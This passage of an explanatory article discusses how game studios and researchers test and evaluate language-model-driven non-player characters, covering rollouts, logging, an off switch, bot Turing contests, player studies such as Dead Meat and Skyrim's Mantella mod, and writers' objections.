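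The studio should choose these players at random, because volunteers tend to like the idea already and may forgive flaws that others won't. If the test goes well with the first group, the studio can expand it to 10 per cent of players and then to everyone, waiting for complaints at each step. Krafton similarly limited its beta of PUBG Ally to one map, one mode and two weeks.

A studio needs good logs to find the cause of a failure, since a player may have provoked a character, the game may have sent a faulty prompt, or the supplier may have just changed the model. The logs should contain the model's version, the full prompt, the state of the game world and the result of each check. Because the prompt includes the player's words, the studio has to tell players what it keeps and should delete most of it soon.

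The studio also needs an off switch, a server setting that replaces generated speech with prewritten lines without a new release of the game. It should work for a single character or topic as well as for the whole town, so that a problem with the guard doesn't also turn off the shopkeeper's generated speech. The team should agree in advance on what will trigger it, such as two confirmed slurs within an hour. Like a patch, the setting can't reach a local model while the player is offline.

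The switch is useful only if the game still works with the model turned off, so testers should play every quest from beginning to end in that state before release. If they haven't, the team will hesitate to use the switch even when a guard is being rude to players, because without the model he might not be able to open the gate.

### Human or bot

A guard can pass all these tests and still not be believable to players. One way to measure believability is to ask people to tell bots from human players. BotPrize, a contest that began in 2008, did this in the shooter *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Bots and people fought in the same arena, and judges decided which opponents were human.

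In 2012, UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, and MirrorBot, by the programmer Mihai Polceanu, became the first bots to pass the 50 per cent mark. Judges took each bot for human about 52 per cent of the time, but recognised the real humans as human only about 40 per cent of the time. The bots probably scored higher than people because they produced the signs that judges were looking for. MirrorBot, for example, imitated the movements of players it met, which could look like a person responding.

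Gao and Emami (2023) applied a similar idea to writing in The Turing Quest, a benchmark in which judges assess generated character scripts. Scripts from their system, which used the language model GPT-3, could deceive the judges. Passing for human matters less for the shopkeeper than making players feel that she remembers them and means what she says.

### Questionnaires and comparisons

Most researchers ask players to fill in a questionnaire. Standard ones, such as the Game User Experience Satisfaction Scale (GUESS), allow comparisons between studies, but they measure how satisfying a game is. A player can enjoy making Darth Vader swear without finding him believable.

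A rating also means little without something to compare it with. Mian and colleagues found that 16 of their 42 studies had no baseline. Nineteen compared a system with versions of itself that lacked some part, as Park and colleagues did in Smallville. This shows whether the part helps, but not whether the whole character is better than a scripted one. Only seven compared a system with scripted dialogue or static characters.

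The typical user study had 25 to 30 participants, often students at one university. If 21 of 30 players prefer a generated shopkeeper, the share of all similar players who prefer it could plausibly be from 52 to 83 per cent.

Researchers also cannot combine the results, because the field has no shared benchmark for believability. The studies used at least eight different measures, from questionnaires to the share of tasks completed. Mian and colleagues point out that nobody can rank a system that succeeds at 85 per cent of its tasks against one that scores 3.8 on a questionnaire. They propose a public game with fixed scenarios, known correct answers and a standard player study whose hypotheses researchers register in advance. This would help, but developers would soon tune their characters to the fixed scenarios, so someone would have to keep writing new ones.

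Short sessions hide the faults that matter most in a long game. Suppose a shopkeeper contradicts herself on average once in 200 exchanges. If players each have 40 exchanges with her in one sitting, 82 per cent of them will see no contradiction. A player who has 40 exchanges with her every evening for a month will see about six.

### Sixty-eight players and a murder mystery

The University of Bristol and Meaning Machine, a studio that makes games with generated characters, together ran the largest recent player study described here. Players questioned suspects in *Dead Meat*, a murder mystery in which they can ask anything they like. ZDNet Korea reports that 68 people played for about 20 minutes each, gave an interview and rated the experience from 1 to 10. Of these, 96 per cent gave it 6 or more. *Game Developers Conference GDC 2026* (2026), the University of Bristol's record of the talk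 that presented the results, reports that 95 per cent enjoyed it. Since 65 of 68 is 95.6 per cent, both figures probably describe the same 65 people.

The university also reports that 97 per cent found the game rewarding and 75 per cent felt able to express themselves or make meaningful choices. ZDNet Korea adds that 90 per cent rated creative freedom at least 5 out of 10, and 87 per cent did the same for immersion. Because 5 is just below the middle of a 1-to-10 scale, those last two figures may include some lukewarm answers.

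The study shows that people who try this kind of game for 20 minutes can enjoy it a great deal. It is weaker evidence about players in general, because participants volunteered and people who dislike the idea of AI characters are less likely to do so. Bristol Digital Game Lab's *Recap* (2025) states that Meaning Machine led the wider project. PC Gamer's *Company that makes generative AI-powered NPCs reports that 95% of players enjoy* points out the conflict of interest in its headline, and its writer found the characters' AI voices slightly off-putting. The researchers acknowledge the small sample, the short sessions and the studio's involvement, though public money paid for the work.

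The reported results also include no scripted version of *Dead Meat* to compare against. Players may have enjoyed the mystery, the cartoon style or the novelty as much as the generated answers. The 68 sessions are the first half of a study with 122, but more sessions of the same kind wouldn't show how much the generated answers added to players' enjoyment.

A study of *Skyrim* comes closer to a comparison, because that game already has hundreds of scripted characters. In *LLM-Powered NPCs*, Trukhin, Isaksson and Palosaari Eladhari (2026) observed and interviewed people who used Mantella, a mod (unofficial add-on) that lets players hold open conversations with those characters. Players found conversation more natural than with the usual characters and had a stronger sense that their choices mattered. They also ran into slow replies and incoherent answers, and the researchers concluded that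 AI characters need clear limits to stay consistent with the story. Interviews help explain why players react as they do, but not how common each reaction would be among *Skyrim*'s millions of players.

### What writers object to

Many game developers are unconvinced. *Why so many game developers don't want to use generative AI* (Wood, 2026) gathers the views of more than 30 developers, although people who answer a journalist aren't a random sample. Mike Cook, a game designer and AI researcher at King's College London, points out in a magazine feature on Readly (2024) that older games such as *Creatures* used AI to make characters that learned from experience. He says many current proposals are meant "to replace things people already do just fine", such as writing.

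hey.paris' *Constraints are the point* sets out the objection from a narrative designer's side. Somebody designs a game character to do particular jobs, such as delivering a crucial fact, creating an emotional moment or moving the story on. The best dialogue is often the most efficient, so the limits on what a character says are part of what gives the words their force. By this standard, a shopkeeper who will chat about anything for 20 minutes is worse than one who mentions her son once, at the right time.

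In RPGFan's *1P Missions*, a critic describes telling a lonely character in *Where Winds Meet* about a martial arts tournament. The character asked what kind of tournament it was, though it was taking place ten feet away. The critic was charmed at first but soon felt the limits of the characterisation, and had to quit the conversation to get away.

The players in Bristol and the writers are mostly judging different things. The study's questions about reward and self-expression measure freedom, probably mixed with novelty, while the writers care about whether a character's words mean something in the story. A player could enjoy interrogating a suspect in their own words and a week later remember nothing the suspect said. One participant also told the researchers that the freedom could feel like a burden.

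Meaning Machine, a studio that sells open conversation, has found that it needs more authorship, which partly supports the writers. CoSTAR Foresight Lab's *Meaning Machine* reports that the studio trained a model on its own dialogue and got good results, but that the output sometimes fell into loops with no satisfying story beats. For a later project, *Blood Will Out*, the studio built what its creative lead, Thomas Keane, jokingly calls "the bully system", which gives authors tight control over what the AI may do as it generates each reply.

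Writers' objections apply less to the parts of a game that nobody would otherwise write. No studio will pay someone to script the shopkeeper's opinion of every hat a player might wear. The question is whether players value such talk once they are used to it, and a studio could find out with three versions of her:

| Version | How the player speaks | Where her reply comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Menu | Picks a written line | A writer |
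| Matched | Types anything | The closest reply from a writer's collection |
| Generated | Types anything | A language model |

Each player would get one version, and all versions would have the same quests, voice and delay. Comparing the first two would show what players gain from using their own words, and comparing the last two would show what generated replies add. Asking players again after a month would show how much of either effect was novelty. To test whether the shopkeeper's story had meant anything to players, the researchers could ask them a week later whom she lost in the war and why they think she told them.
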